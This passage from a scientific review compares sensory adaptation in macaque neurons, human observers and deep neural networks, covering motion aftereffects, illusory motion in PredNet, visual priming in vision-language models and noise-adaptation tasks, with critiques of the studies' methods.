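This subtraction cancels any shift that both adapters cause. The monkeys' decoded positions shifted a significant 0.71 degrees left after one adapter and a non-significant 0.14 degrees right after the other. A shift of about 0.42 degrees against each adapter, combined with a leftward shift of 0.29 degrees in both conditions, would produce these uneven results. But the subtraction does not remove differences between recording sessions, and each session used only one direction of motion. The human comparison has a similar weakness because different people saw each adapter. The statistical tests compared pictures rather than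 people, so they do not rule out that one group clicked further left. Earlier experiments tested the same people in both conditions, which makes this less of a concern for the human effect than for the neural one.

Adaptation also changed how the neurons' responses varied across pictures. Some recording sites kept nearly the same pattern of responses across the 40 pictures, while others changed considerably. The researchers compared the whole population before and after adaptation with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of responses arrange the same pictures. After rightward motion the similarity was 0.36, well below the ceiling of 0.56 set by noise. After leftward motion it was 0.32, with a ceiling of 0.37, so the evidence for a change is again stronger for rightward motion.

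### Position in the networks

Yakubovskaya and colleagues tested nine networks that other laboratories had already trained. Seven were static: AlexNet, VGG-16, four versions of the convolutional network ResNet, and the vision transformer ViT-L32. The other two were SlowFast, which recognizes actions in video, and ConvRNN, a recurrent network that recognizes objects. In each network, they used the layer that best matches recordings from the inferior temporal cortex and trained the same kind of decoder as for the neurons.

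Position was easy to decode from most of the networks. For ResNet-18, decoded and true positions correlated at 0.81 horizontally and 0.85 vertically, close to the results for VGG-16. The correlations for ViT-L32 were lower, at 0.59 and 0.70, but still about as high as those for the neurons. A lack of information about position therefore cannot explain why the networks showed so little of the aftereffect.

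| System | Difference between leftward and rightward adapters |
| --- | --- |
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque neurons | 0.84° |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016° |
| Five static networks with simulated suppression | −0.0002° to 0.0018° |

Positive values are shifts against the direction of the adapter. Unmodified static networks would always give zero, so the researchers modified them in two ways.

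### Simulated suppression

The first modification made each unit's response decay over time:

*r*(*t*) = *C* × e^(−*t*/τ)

*C* is the unit's original response to the test picture, *t* is the duration of the simulated adapter, and τ sets how slowly the response decays. Yakubovskaya and colleagues estimated a range of τ values from the responses of the monkeys' neurons to the drifting stripes, then gave each network unit a random value from that range.

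The suppression made the decoded positions less consistent with the original ones, lowering their correlation to 0.69, about the same as for the neurons. But it did not shift the positions systematically in either direction. The researchers conclude that suppression alone cannot explain the aftereffect.

That conclusion is too broad, because the simulated suppression did not depend on the adapter. The networks never received the drifting stripes, and a unit's τ was unrelated to how strongly the stripes would have excited it. In Vinken and colleagues' rule, by contrast, the units that respond most to the adapter are suppressed the most.

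For example, suppose a decoder computes an object's position by subtracting the average response of 100 units that respond to objects on the left from the average of 100 units that respond to objects on the right. For an object in the centre, every unit responds with 1, so the decoded position is 0. If random suppression leaves the units with 60% of their responses on average, both averages fall to about 0.6 and the position stays near 0. The position shifts left only if the right-hand units are suppressed more than the left-hand units. If the right-hand units kept 50% of their responses and the left-hand units 70%, the decoded position would be −0.2.

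But replacing the random decay with Vinken and colleagues' rule would probably not be enough. Stripes drifting to the right produce the same images as stripes drifting to the left, in reverse order. A unit that responds to each image separately has nearly the same average activity in both cases, so it builds up nearly the same suppression. For the two adapters to have opposite effects, the network also needs units that distinguish directions of motion, as MT neurons do.

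### Imposing the monkeys' adaptation on a network

The second modification came closer to the human result. Yakubovskaya and colleagues call it "neuralization", and it had four steps:

1. Fit a linear formula that converts the network's response to a picture into the response of the monkeys' neurons before adaptation.
2. Convert this into the neurons' response after adaptation, with a second formula fitted to the recordings.
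3. Convert the result back into network activations.
4. Apply the original position decoder.

Fitting and testing used separate pictures. In VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained without labels, the decoded positions now shifted in opposite directions for the two adapters, as they do in people and monkeys.

The shift came from the recordings, because the second step includes the change that adaptation caused in the neurons. The result shows that these networks' activations can represent a shifted position that the original decoder can read. It does not show how a network could produce the shift itself.

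### Networks that take in earlier frames

A null result from SlowFast or ConvRNN is more informative than one from a static network, because in those two networks earlier frames could have changed the response to the picture.

SlowFast has a slow pathway that samples eight frames of a clip and a fast pathway that samples 32 frames and has fewer units per layer. The fast pathway passes information about rapid changes to the slow one. Yakubovskaya and colleagues gave the network clips with 3 seconds of drifting stripes followed by 100 milliseconds of a picture, and decoded position from the slow pathway. Decoded positions before and after adaptation correlated at 0.95.

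ConvRNN has recurrent connections within its layers and feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones. It received 180 frames of drifting stripes, 12 grey frames and six frames of the picture. Its difference between adapters was just below zero.

ConvRNN's training may explain its result. The network learned to name objects in photographs and received the same photograph at every time step, so nothing in its training required an aftereffect. By contrast, earlier images matter when a network learns to recognize objects in changing noise.

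The SlowFast result is less clear. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2024) reported in a conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the one in monkeys, but they did not give its size. The difference in the later study was 0.019 degrees, which is about 17 times smaller than in people but in the same direction. It is about five standard errors from zero, calculated from the reported variation across the 40 pictures. The later study tested whether SlowFast differed from people and monkeys, and found that it clearly did, but did not report a test against zero. Both reports could therefore describe a real but very small effect. However, consistency across pictures is weak evidence for an aftereffect, because ResNet-18 with random suppression also had a tiny, consistent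 difference even though it never received the adapter.

The sampling of frames in SlowFast makes the null results harder to interpret. If the eight frames were spread evenly over the 3.1-second clip, they would be about 0.4 seconds apart, and at most one would show the object. If they came mainly from the end of the clip, few would show the striped adapter. The study reports the durations but not how many sampled frames showed the adapter and how many showed the object.

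The second is a rescaling step. Yakubovskaya and colleagues rescaled the networks' activations, but not the neurons' responses, by their minimum and maximum across the pictures. Suppose a unit responds to three pictures with 2, 4 and 6 before adaptation and with 1, 3 and 5 afterward. If the researchers rescaled the two conditions separately, both sets would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the decoder could not detect the change. Using the range from before adaptation for every condition would avoid this, for the same reason that the decoder must stay fixed. The researchers do not say which range they used.

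Earlier frames can affect the position that a video network encodes. In *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar compared people with networks on videos of camouflaged animals. People estimated an animal's position and size better when it moved. So did several video networks, by combining information over time, but image networks did not. So a video network can use earlier frames to locate an object without shifting its estimate after a motion adapter.

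One reason may be that these networks encode motion only through changes in an object's appearance. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compares video networks with neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex. It reports that the networks' activations distinguished directions of motion in natural videos, but did no better than chance when the videos had no cues from object appearance. The neurons' responses still distinguished the directions without those cues. If a layer barely distinguishes leftward from rightward stripes, the two adapters will leave it in nearly the same state.

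An experimenter could check this by training a second decoder to identify the adapter's direction from the layer's response to the test picture. If the decoder performs at chance, information about the adapter probably did not reach that layer in a usable form. If it performs above chance, the layer retains information about the adapter, but this does not affect the position the layer encodes. The experimenter cannot distinguish these two explanations with the position test alone.

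### Illusory motion in PredNet

Researchers also test networks with still images that appear to move. The best known is Rotating Snakes, a pattern of rings whose repeating colours make them seem to turn.

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested PredNet, a recurrent network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Each layer predicts its own input and passes only the error to the next layer. The design follows predictive coding, a theory that the brain works in a similar way. PredNet learned from videos that visitors to Disney World recorded with cameras on their caps.

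Watanabe and colleagues then gave PredNet 20 identical copies of Rotating Snakes and had it predict the next frames. They used a standard computer-vision program to measure the motion between the predicted frames. The rings turned in the direction that people report, but a control image with the same colours in a different order produced almost no rotation. They took this as support for the idea that predictive coding explains the illusion.

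Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, found that the result depended on the individual network. They first replicated it in a trained PredNet that Watanabe's group had shared, then trained ten more copies on the same videos, changing only the random starting weights. Four predicted rotation in the human direction, one predicted the opposite rotation, and five predicted weak motion or none around the centre.

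None of the copies predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the pattern, although people perceive rotation in it. Ten further copies trained on greyscale video also predicted no rotation, so unfamiliarity with greyscale images was not the reason. For a related illusion made from colour gradients, four of the original ten copies predicted clockwise rotation and four predicted counterclockwise rotation.

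Kirubeswaran and Storrs conclude that predictive coding does not reliably produce human-like illusory motion. The results of the position tests may also be unreliable, since Yakubovskaya and colleagues used one trained copy of each network. Another copy of SlowFast might give a larger difference, or one in the opposite direction.

### Other networks and simulated eye movements

The Rotating Snakes illusion is strongest when people move their eyes or blink, so a sequence of identical frames may leave out part of its cause. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten networks and other models that estimate motion. The image stayed constant, appeared suddenly, or made small or large shifts that imitated eye movements. They scored each model's output from −1 to 1 by its agreement with the rotation people report.

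Most models scored near zero in every condition, although nine of the ten detected real rotation. Only one, called Dual, partly matched people. It combines a pathway that detects moving patterns of light and dark with another that detects more complex motion, and it refines its estimate over several recurrent steps. It did best with small image shifts and with greyscale or blue-yellow patterns. For red-green patterns, it often indicated rotation in the wrong direction. Removing either pathway and retraining the network substantially reduced the match.

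Even a close match would leave the human mechanism uncertain. The conference abstract *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* (Cheng, Rosario and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single explanation of the Rotating Snakes illusion has gained consensus.

These experiments do not test adaptation, because the illusion comes from the pattern itself and the researchers did not compare responses to the same image after different adapters. PredNet's memory would make such a comparison possible. An experimenter could show stripes drifting left or right, follow them with identical frames of a still image, and measure the motion in the predictions. Immediately after the stripes, PredNet might continue their motion, since it learned to extrapolate. A motion aftereffect would require predicted motion in the opposite direction.

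### Priming in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An image in its prompt can change its answer to a question about something else, an effect called priming.

In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Each prompt contained the rules and an irrelevant picture of a person who was either kind and helpful or aggressive and selfish. Ong used 30 pictures of each kind and 200 rounds per picture.

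Five of the six models defected more often with the aggressive pictures. Qwen 2.5 VL, for example, defected in an average of 60 rounds out of 200 with kind pictures and 77 with aggressive ones. LLaMA-3.2 showed no difference. For Pixtral-12B, the presence of a picture mattered more than its content. It defected in 74 rounds without a picture, 126 with kind pictures and 147 with aggressive ones.

This is not adaptation, because the model computed its choice from the picture and the question together, much as a person might answer with the picture still in view. Every round also began with a new prompt that contained no earlier rounds, so nothing carried over between answers.

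In another experiment, Ong put the game's payoffs in a coloured table. Gemini 2.0 Flash defected in 380 of 1,000 rounds when mutual cooperation was green and mutual defection red, and in 964 when the colours were reversed. The prompt included the table when the model chose, so this too was a response to the current input.

Putting the adapter and the test stimulus in the same input does not rule out adaptation, since a video clip also contains both. But Ong's experiment had no test image. An adapt-then-test procedure would put two images in the prompt, vary the first and measure the response to the second.

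Even then, a changed answer would not be enough to show that the vision encoder had adapted. In many vision-language models, a static encoder processes each image separately, so its response to the second image cannot depend on the first. The language model then combines the results, and its answer might change because it compares the two images or because the first one suggests a certain kind of answer. Ong found that asking the models to reason step by step reduced the priming effect in Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral-12B, which suggests that at least part of the effect came from how they chose an answer.

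Replacing the first image with a written description would be a useful control. If the words "stripes drifting to the right" shifted the reported position of an object as much as a video of the stripes did, the shift would not depend on visual exposure to motion.

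## Trained adaptation compared with human performance

Training can give a network useful adaptation only if earlier images help with the task. Vinken and colleagues designed such a task, in which the observer sees a pattern of visual noise and then has to name an object hidden in the same noise. If the observer responds less to the noise the second time, the object should be easier to recognize. People and networks can both do the task, so researchers can compare how much each gains from adaptation.

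### An object hidden in noise

Suppose each unit responds to one small spot in the image, and its response is the noise at that spot, *n*, plus any contribution from the object, *d*. The unit then subtracts half of its response to the adapter from its response to the test image. If the noise is the same in both images, the result is *n* + *d* − *n*/2 = *d* + *n*/2, which is the whole object and half the noise.

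If the adapter has a different noise pattern, *m*, the result is *n* + *d* − *m*/2, which keeps all of the original noise and adds half of another pattern. The strengths of independent random patterns combine as squares, so the total noise is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 times its original strength. Performance should therefore improve after adapting to the same noise and get slightly worse after adapting to different noise.

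Vinken and colleagues tested 15 people with noisy drawings of apples, cars, faces, fish and flowers. The adapter, a noise pattern, lasted between half a second and 4 seconds. After a blank of up to half a second, the noisy drawing appeared for half a second. Without an adapter, participants were right 59.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Adapting to the same noise as in the drawing raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points. Accuracy was 9.6 points higher after the same noise than after different noise, so adapting to different noise had almost no effect.

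Vinken and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation to light and dark at each spot, perhaps partly in the retina, could explain the gain without any adaptation to objects. They doubt that the retina's light receptors explain the whole gain, because each square of noise was only 0.3 degrees wide and people cannot hold their eyes perfectly still.

### What the networks learned

Each network trial had three time steps, one each for the adapter, the blank and the test image. Training adjusted the ordinary weights of a small network. In every layer but the last, it also adjusted the suppression rule's α, which controls how slowly the adaptation state changes, and β, which controls how strongly that state suppresses the response. Since β started at zero and could become negative, training could have produced no adaptation, or enhancement instead of suppression.

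Trained adaptation produced suppression, most strongly in the first two convolutional layers. Averaged over 30 training runs, accuracy was 97.9% with adaptation states and 74.8% without them. This gain of 23 percentage points is much larger than the human gain, but the comparison is only rough because the networks practised on 500,000 drawings and their noise was about twice as strong as the noise that people saw.

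The learned values of α were low, whereas AlexNet's was 0.96. The short trials may explain this. If the blank produces no response, the state at the test step is α(1 − α) times the response to the adapter, which is 25% of that response when α is 0.5 but less than 4% when α is 0.96. A slowly changing state would have been nearly useless in these trials, so the learned α is not good evidence of how long adaptation should last in a visual system.

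### Changing the noise

Vinken and colleagues also trained a network with lateral recurrence instead of adaptation states. It was as accurate as the network with intrinsic suppression when the test noise was Gaussian, like the training noise.

They then changed the noise in three ways:

- **Stronger Gaussian noise.** The recurrent network generalized poorly.
- **Uniform noise**, in which every value within a range is equally likely. The recurrent network failed markedly.
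- **Gaussian noise with a constant added**, which changes the overall brightness. The recurrent network failed here too.

The network with intrinsic suppression did well in all three cases. The recurrent network has far more weights, but this does not fully explain the difference in performance, which remained when both networks had the same number of parameters. Another possible reason is that the recurrent network has to carry the noise pattern through the blank step as activity, and weights that do this for one range of activity may not do it for another.

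These results show that suppression is the more robust solution for this network and task. Vinken and colleagues tested people with only one type of noise, so the results do not establish that people use suppression.

### Digits at five contrasts

In *Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation*, Brands, Oz and colleagues (2026) made the task more informative by varying the object's contrast. Twenty-one people identified the digits 3, 6, 8 and 9 at contrasts from 50% to 90%. The adapter lasted 1.5 seconds and was either the same noise as in the test image, different noise or a blank. A grey screen followed for 134 milliseconds, then the test image for half a second.

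Participants identified 98% of the digits without noise and 61% with it, against 25% for guessing. The effect of the adapter depended on contrast:

| Digit contrast | Effect of the adapter on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 50% and 60% | No effect |
| 70% | Better after either noise adapter than after a blank |
| 80% and 90% | Better after the same noise than after different noise or a blank |

Reaction times followed a different pattern. At every contrast, people answered faster after either noise adapter than after a blank, and the difference was largest for the faintest digits.

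Brands and colleagues also recorded EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp. Within about 100 milliseconds, responses to the test image differed between noise and blank adapters. Responses differed between same and different noise only after 341 milliseconds. A decoder could not identify the digit from the EEG after a blank adapter but did better than chance after either kind of noise. Its accuracy was significantly higher after the same noise than after a blank.

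### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published *Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation* with three reviews and without revisions. Its assessment describes the results as solid but weakened by several concerns. The reviewers' most serious objection is that people may simply have detected a change. When the noise stays the same, only the digit's pixels change, and the blank was so short that ordinary motion detectors could have picked up the change without any adaptation.

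A longer blank would help to separate the two explanations. Vinken and colleagues used blanks of 50, 250 and 500 milliseconds and made their data public, so researchers could check whether the gain from the same noise persists after the 500-millisecond blank. In the three-step networks, the explanations are hard to separate even in principle, because a unit that subtracts much of its response to a recent image is itself a kind of change detector.

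The same reviewer suggests that the noise adapters sped up responses by signalling when the digit would appear. This would explain why both kinds of noise had the same effect on reaction time, but not why people were more accurate after the same noise than after different noise, since both gave the same timing cue.

The EEG results are weaker than the behavioural ones. One reviewer argues that differences after 300 milliseconds probably reflect decisions rather than sensory adaptation. The decoder also learned from trials in all three conditions, and two thirds of them had a noise adapter, which could have made it less accurate on the blank trials. Another reviewer thinks the paper would be stronger without the EEG data and asks whether the effect also occurs with real objects in natural scenes.

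### Three steps or twenty-one

Brands and colleagues trained five copies each of networks with intrinsic suppression, temporal divisive normalization or lateral recurrence on the same task. When the adapter, the blank and the test each lasted one step, all three types did better if the adapter had the same noise as the test than if it had different noise. This gain was larger for faint digits than for clear ones, whereas humans gained more for clear digits.

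The researchers suspected that one step was too short for adaptation to build up, since people had seen the adapter for 1.5 seconds. They trained new networks on longer trials, with up to 15 steps of adapter, one of blank and five of test. In these networks the gain shrank for faint digits but not for clear ones, which is closer to the human pattern. Networks with suppression or normalization matched that pattern better than those with recurrence, which still showed quite a large gain for faint digits.

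A simpler possible explanation for the wrong pattern is that a network that already identifies nearly all the clear digits has little room to improve on them. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Adaptation makes the digit 25% stronger relative to the noise for two observers, at both contrasts. Observer B is twice as sensitive as observer A, and both follow the same standard curve relating strength to accuracy.

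| Observer | Contrast | Before | After | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Low | 36.1% | 41.6% | 5.5 |
| A | High | 60.5% | 72.4% | 11.9 |
| B | Low | 60.5% | 72.4% | 11.9 |
| B | High | 94.2% | 98.6% | 4.4 |

Observer A gains more from adaptation at high contrast, as people do, and observer B gains more at low contrast, as the three-step networks do, even though adaptation works in exactly the same way in both observers. One of the *eLife* reviewers raises this concern, noting that the networks that matched people worst were also closest to perfect accuracy. A good control would be to make the task harder for those networks until their average accuracy matched people's.

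The longer trials also extended both the adapter, from one step to 15, and the test, from one step to five. The networks gave their answer at the last step, after their units had been adapting to the digit itself for several steps. This could have reduced accuracy for faint digits, whatever the length of the adapter. Lengthening the adapter and the test separately would show which change affects accuracy.

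### Shifting the noise between adapter and test

Brands and colleagues also moved the noise by a few pixels between the adapter and the test image. The shift reduced accuracy in all the networks. With three-step trials, the type of mechanism made less difference. As the trials got longer, the networks with divisive normalization lost less accuracy from the shift, while those with suppression or recurrence did not improve significantly.

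Brands and colleagues suggest that this is because normalization scales a response instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it. Suppose a unit responded strongly to the adapter, and its adaptation either subtracts 4 from its response or halves it. When the noise moves away, part of the digit gives the unit a drive of 3. Subtraction reduces its response to zero, so that part of the digit disappears, whereas halving leaves a response of 1.5.

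Tolerance of small shifts would be useful to people because their eyes are never completely still. In the experiment by Vinken and colleagues, participants' gaze could vary by up to a degree while the adapter was shown, which is more than the width of three noise squares. However, Brands and colleagues did not shift the noise for their human participants, so their test measures how robust the networks are, not how closely they resemble people. Each network's accuracy is measured relative to its own accuracy without a shift, so the most robust network may not be the most accurate.

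The name "divisive normalization" could also mislead. As a reviewer points out, it usually means dividing a neuron's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. The version in these networks depends only on the unit's own past activity. The result favours scaling over subtraction, but it is not evidence about pooling between neurons.

### Accuracy and resemblance to people

The recurrent networks were the most accurate overall, but the other networks matched the human pattern more closely because they did worse on faint digits. Training rewards accuracy, not similarity to people, so a flexible mechanism can find a better solution than the one people use.

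Brands and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy reflects a trade-off in adaptation itself. A system that filters out what it has recently seen may also lose weak signals that resemble it. Suppression and normalization have only a few settings per layer, so they cannot weaken a unit's response to noise without also weakening its response to a faint digit. A recurrent network can combine signals from different units, so it may avoid this trade-off.

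This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a closer human match is limited. Brands and colleagues judged the match by the shape of the accuracy curves, which, according to a reviewer, do not clearly rule out a human-like pattern in the recurrent networks. A stronger test would be to measure how quickly the gain rises with contrast in each trained copy and compare this with the range among people.

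Matching human accuracy would not identify the mechanism either. In the 2020 experiment, networks with suppression and networks with recurrence reached the same accuracy on familiar noise by different means. AlexNet with untrained suppression also matched the size of the human gain, but only after Vinken and colleagues weakened the suppression.

The time course of the activity is further evidence, though it is not decisive. In the study by Brands and colleagues, activity fell during the adapter in the networks with suppression or normalization and rose in the recurrent ones. But recurrence does not always make activity rise. In *Modeling Dynamical Vision*, Gutzen and Lindsay (2025) trained recurrent networks with no adaptation state to classify photographs. The version in which all the units at a given image position could influence one another showed adaptation effects like those recorded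 in human cortex. It was also the most accurate of the four versions compared, at 71.7%, so a network can be more accurate than others and still resemble the brain.

### Rapid sequences of images

Sörensen and colleagues compared people and networks on a task in which each image interferes with the next. Thirty-six people watched rapid sequences of photographs, each shown for 13 to 160 milliseconds, and reported whether any photograph belonged to a named category, such as grassy hills. The researchers trained their recurrent network, BLnext, before adding adaptation to it, so the adaptation itself was untrained.

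In a separate test with sequences of six images, adaptation improved recognition when each image lasted at least two steps. Resetting the network before every image removed this benefit. Adaptation therefore helped by clearing traces of the previous image rather than by improving recognition in general. The power-law form worked best for slow sequences.

Adaptation also made the network's responses develop faster. Without adaptation, the network best predicted people's answers to individual 13-millisecond sequences when each image lasted six steps, but two steps were enough with power-law adaptation.

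Here too, high accuracy did not bring a closer resemblance to people. Networks that the experimenter reset before every image were far more accurate than people at durations below 160 milliseconds, but they were no better than BLnext at predicting which sequences people would find easy or hard.

The best setting for a network can depend on which of the two measures is used. With power-law adaptation and two steps per image, BLnext distinguished sequences with a target from those without one with a sensitivity of about 1. People's sensitivity was about 0.5 at 13 milliseconds, so the network's overall performance was closer to theirs at 40 milliseconds. A researcher who matched only average performance would have chosen a different number of steps.

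### Adaptation and processing time scales

In the CORnet experiments, adaptation was sufficient but not necessary for a brain-like result. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* (2026) compares the network's activity with recordings from rats rather than with human performance. Varetti, Goldt and Piasini measured two time scales while the network processed videos. The response time scale is how long the average response to a video stays similar to itself. The intrinsic time scale is how long random fluctuations around that average last. In rats, both get longer from one visual area to the next.

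All the versions below contain noise and carry over part of each unit's previous value, with more carried over in later stages.

| Version of CORnet | Response time scales in order | Intrinsic time scales in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With its original recurrence | No | No |
| With adaptation instead of that recurrence | Yes | Yes |
| With neither | Yes | Yes |
| With neither, and with random weights | Yes | No |

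The third version shows that removing the original recurrence, which feeds each stage's previous output back into it, is enough to produce the correct order. The second version has adaptation but also lacks this recurrence, so comparing it with the first does not show that adaptation produces the order. The last version shows that the order of the intrinsic time scales depends on what the network learned, while the order of the response time scales does not.

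### Results for layers and results for units

These studies provide more information about whole networks than about single units. For the networks with trained adaptation, they report accuracy, decoding and average activity, but not the tuning curves of individual units. A positive β after training shows that suppression helped the layer as a whole. All the units in the layer share β, so its value does not show which units contributed to the improvement or what they are tuned to.

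The gain also does not require units tuned to objects. In the networks that Brands and colleagues trained, even a decoder reading the first convolutional layer identified digits better after the same noise than after different noise. As in the opening example, weakening the noise spot by spot is enough to make the digit clearer.

To connect the network's gain in accuracy to single units, an experimenter could measure each unit's selectivity for clean digits, then for noisy digits after adaptation to the same noise and to different noise. For example, a unit might respond with 6 to a clean 3 and 2 to a clean 8. If it responds with about 9 to both digits in noise, but with 5 to the 3 and 2 to the 8 after adapting to the same noise, adaptation has restored most of its preference for the 3. Silencing such units would show whether the gain depends on them.
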